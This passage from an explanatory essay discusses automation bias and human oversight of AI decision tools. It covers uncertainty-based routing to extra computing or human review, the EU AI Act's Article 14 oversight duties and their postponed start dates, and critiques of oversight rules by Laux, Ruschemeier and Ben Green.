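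Learning where a machine fails takes more cases than learning how good it is on average. A machine that is right 70% of the time on a topic has a 17% chance of getting all of the first five questions right. A doctor who sees one patient a month with a rare disease could take years to notice that the machine handles it badly, while a hospital that pooled the records of fifty such doctors might notice within weeks. Gor and colleagues recommend showing users a running record of the AI's successes and failures by subject, and a record shared among users would be more useful still.

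Feedback fails when nobody learns the outcome, as with the patients who never had a biopsy. One remedy is to plant cases with known answers. Airport screening software inserts images of weapons into some X-ray scans and then shows the screener that the image was a test. A hospital could occasionally give its staff wrong advice on an old case and tell them afterwards. This would keep people alert and measure how many errors they catch. But if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, staff will learn to catch only the obvious kind, and if there are too many, staff will start to reject good advice.

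### Extra effort only where there is doubt

A machine could also first give every question a quick answer, spend more computing time only on the doubtful ones, call a person if the doubt remained, and tell the user which of these steps it had taken. This would avoid much of the long computing and human checking.

Suppose a model spends five seconds on each of 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. It marks 200 answers as doubtful, including 70 of the 100 wrong ones, and spends another minute on each. This corrects 40 errors but makes 5 right answers wrong, so 935 are now right. The whole job takes less than a third of the computing time needed to spend a minute on every question.

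| | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 800 | 770 | 96% |
| Quick answer, then extra computing | 200 | 165 | 83% |
| Total | 1,000 | 935 | 94% |

The answers that received more computing are still less reliable than the others, because they were the hard cases. Users might therefore mistake a label such as "the model thought longer about this" for a sign of quality. It would be better to tell them that such answers are right about 83% of the time. The label "checked by a person" has the same problem unless it includes how accurate such checks are.

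Researchers have tested parts of this arrangement. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists based on the risk of cancer rather than the software's own uncertainty, so a person still read every scan. Xu and colleagues routed questions by the model's uncertainty, with almost no gain. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article by psychologists, proposes that an AI should decide alone when it is confident and the user is known to struggle with similar cases, and otherwise ask for a review. The article reports no test of this idea. None of the studies described so far combines extra computing, referral to a person and a label for the user.

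### Should the law require a human check?

The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee "high-risk" AI systems, such as some of those used in education, asylum cases and criminal proceedings. Under the current text (European Commission, *Article 14*), makers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand their limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025).

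The duty doesn't apply yet. Lawmakers postponed it in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as those above, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the same dates for the oversight duty.

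Laux and Ruschemeier have three main criticisms of the law. First, it requires only that people can be aware of the bias, and awareness may not change what they do. Second, it places this duty on the maker, although the bias also depends on how the organisation using the system arranges the work. Third, the duty is hard to enforce, because nobody can prove that someone relied too much on a machine without knowing what the right decision was. The first criticism has some experimental support, as Parasuraman and Manzey report in their review that briefing people about the risk did not reduce automation bias.

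The law does require more than awareness, since the organisation using the system must also choose overseers with the necessary skills. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to current research, which could turn a vague duty into specific ones, such as reporting error rates for each kind of case. A record of first answers would also make enforcement easier, since an inspector could see how often the machine's advice had changed a decision. But Article 14 warns only against relying too much on the system, so an overseer does not breach it by rejecting correct advice, as people in the car experiment mostly did when they overrode the AI.

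For systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition in public places, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. The law waives this requirement for police and border control where it would be disproportionate, so arrests like Robert Dillon's could be exempt. Even where the rule applies, two people looking at the same pair of similar faces may well make the same mistake.

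Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, makes a broader case against such rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect, so the rules create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will check it, then blame that person when it goes wrong. Green argues that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should present evidence that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and then seek public approval. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he adds that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

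Green's own article contains a counterexample that weakens the claim that human oversight doesn't work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen calls about possible child abuse see a risk score from an algorithm, and they overrode many of its errors. People can evidently oversee an algorithm in some settings, and a rule could limit how many cases each overseer handles. The example doesn't weaken the demand for evidence, because testing would show an agency whether its overseers resemble the staff in Allegheny or the participants in the car experiment.

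The In-Mind article raises a different objection, that required human checks can make a good machine's decisions worse. It suggests that people override correct advice partly because they feel they have to contribute something, especially when they are responsible for the result. It still favours keeping people involved, because removing them would limit performance to the machine's level. The chance of doing better is a good reason to look for other arrangements, but a weak reason to keep one in which people have been shown to lower the machine's accuracy.

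A stricter proposal would bar algorithmic tools from most high-stakes decisions unless the tools are clearly better than people. Its supporters argue that people cannot be trained out of complacency. They say a poor tool keeps its users alert and a nearly perfect one makes complacency harmless, so the most dangerous tools are those in between. They would allow some exceptions, for instance where a tool has information that people lack. They also suggest splitting a decision into parts and letting the machine handle alone those it does almost perfectly, as in the New Zealand scheme.

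Relying passively on a tool increases errors when the tool is less accurate than its users. A doctor who is right 90% of the time will drop to 85% by accepting every answer from a machine that is right 85% of the time. If the machine is right 92% of the time, the same doctor will make fewer errors than before, even without thinking. The case for requiring the machine to be better by a clear margin then has to rest on other grounds, such as the loss of skill or errors that fall on particular groups of patients.

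A ban would also exclude tools where they can help most, because a person and a machine can gain the most from each other when they are about equally accurate. The AI in the ScreenTrustCAD study wasn't clearly better than the two radiologists it would have replaced, but one radiologist working with it found more cancers than those two did.
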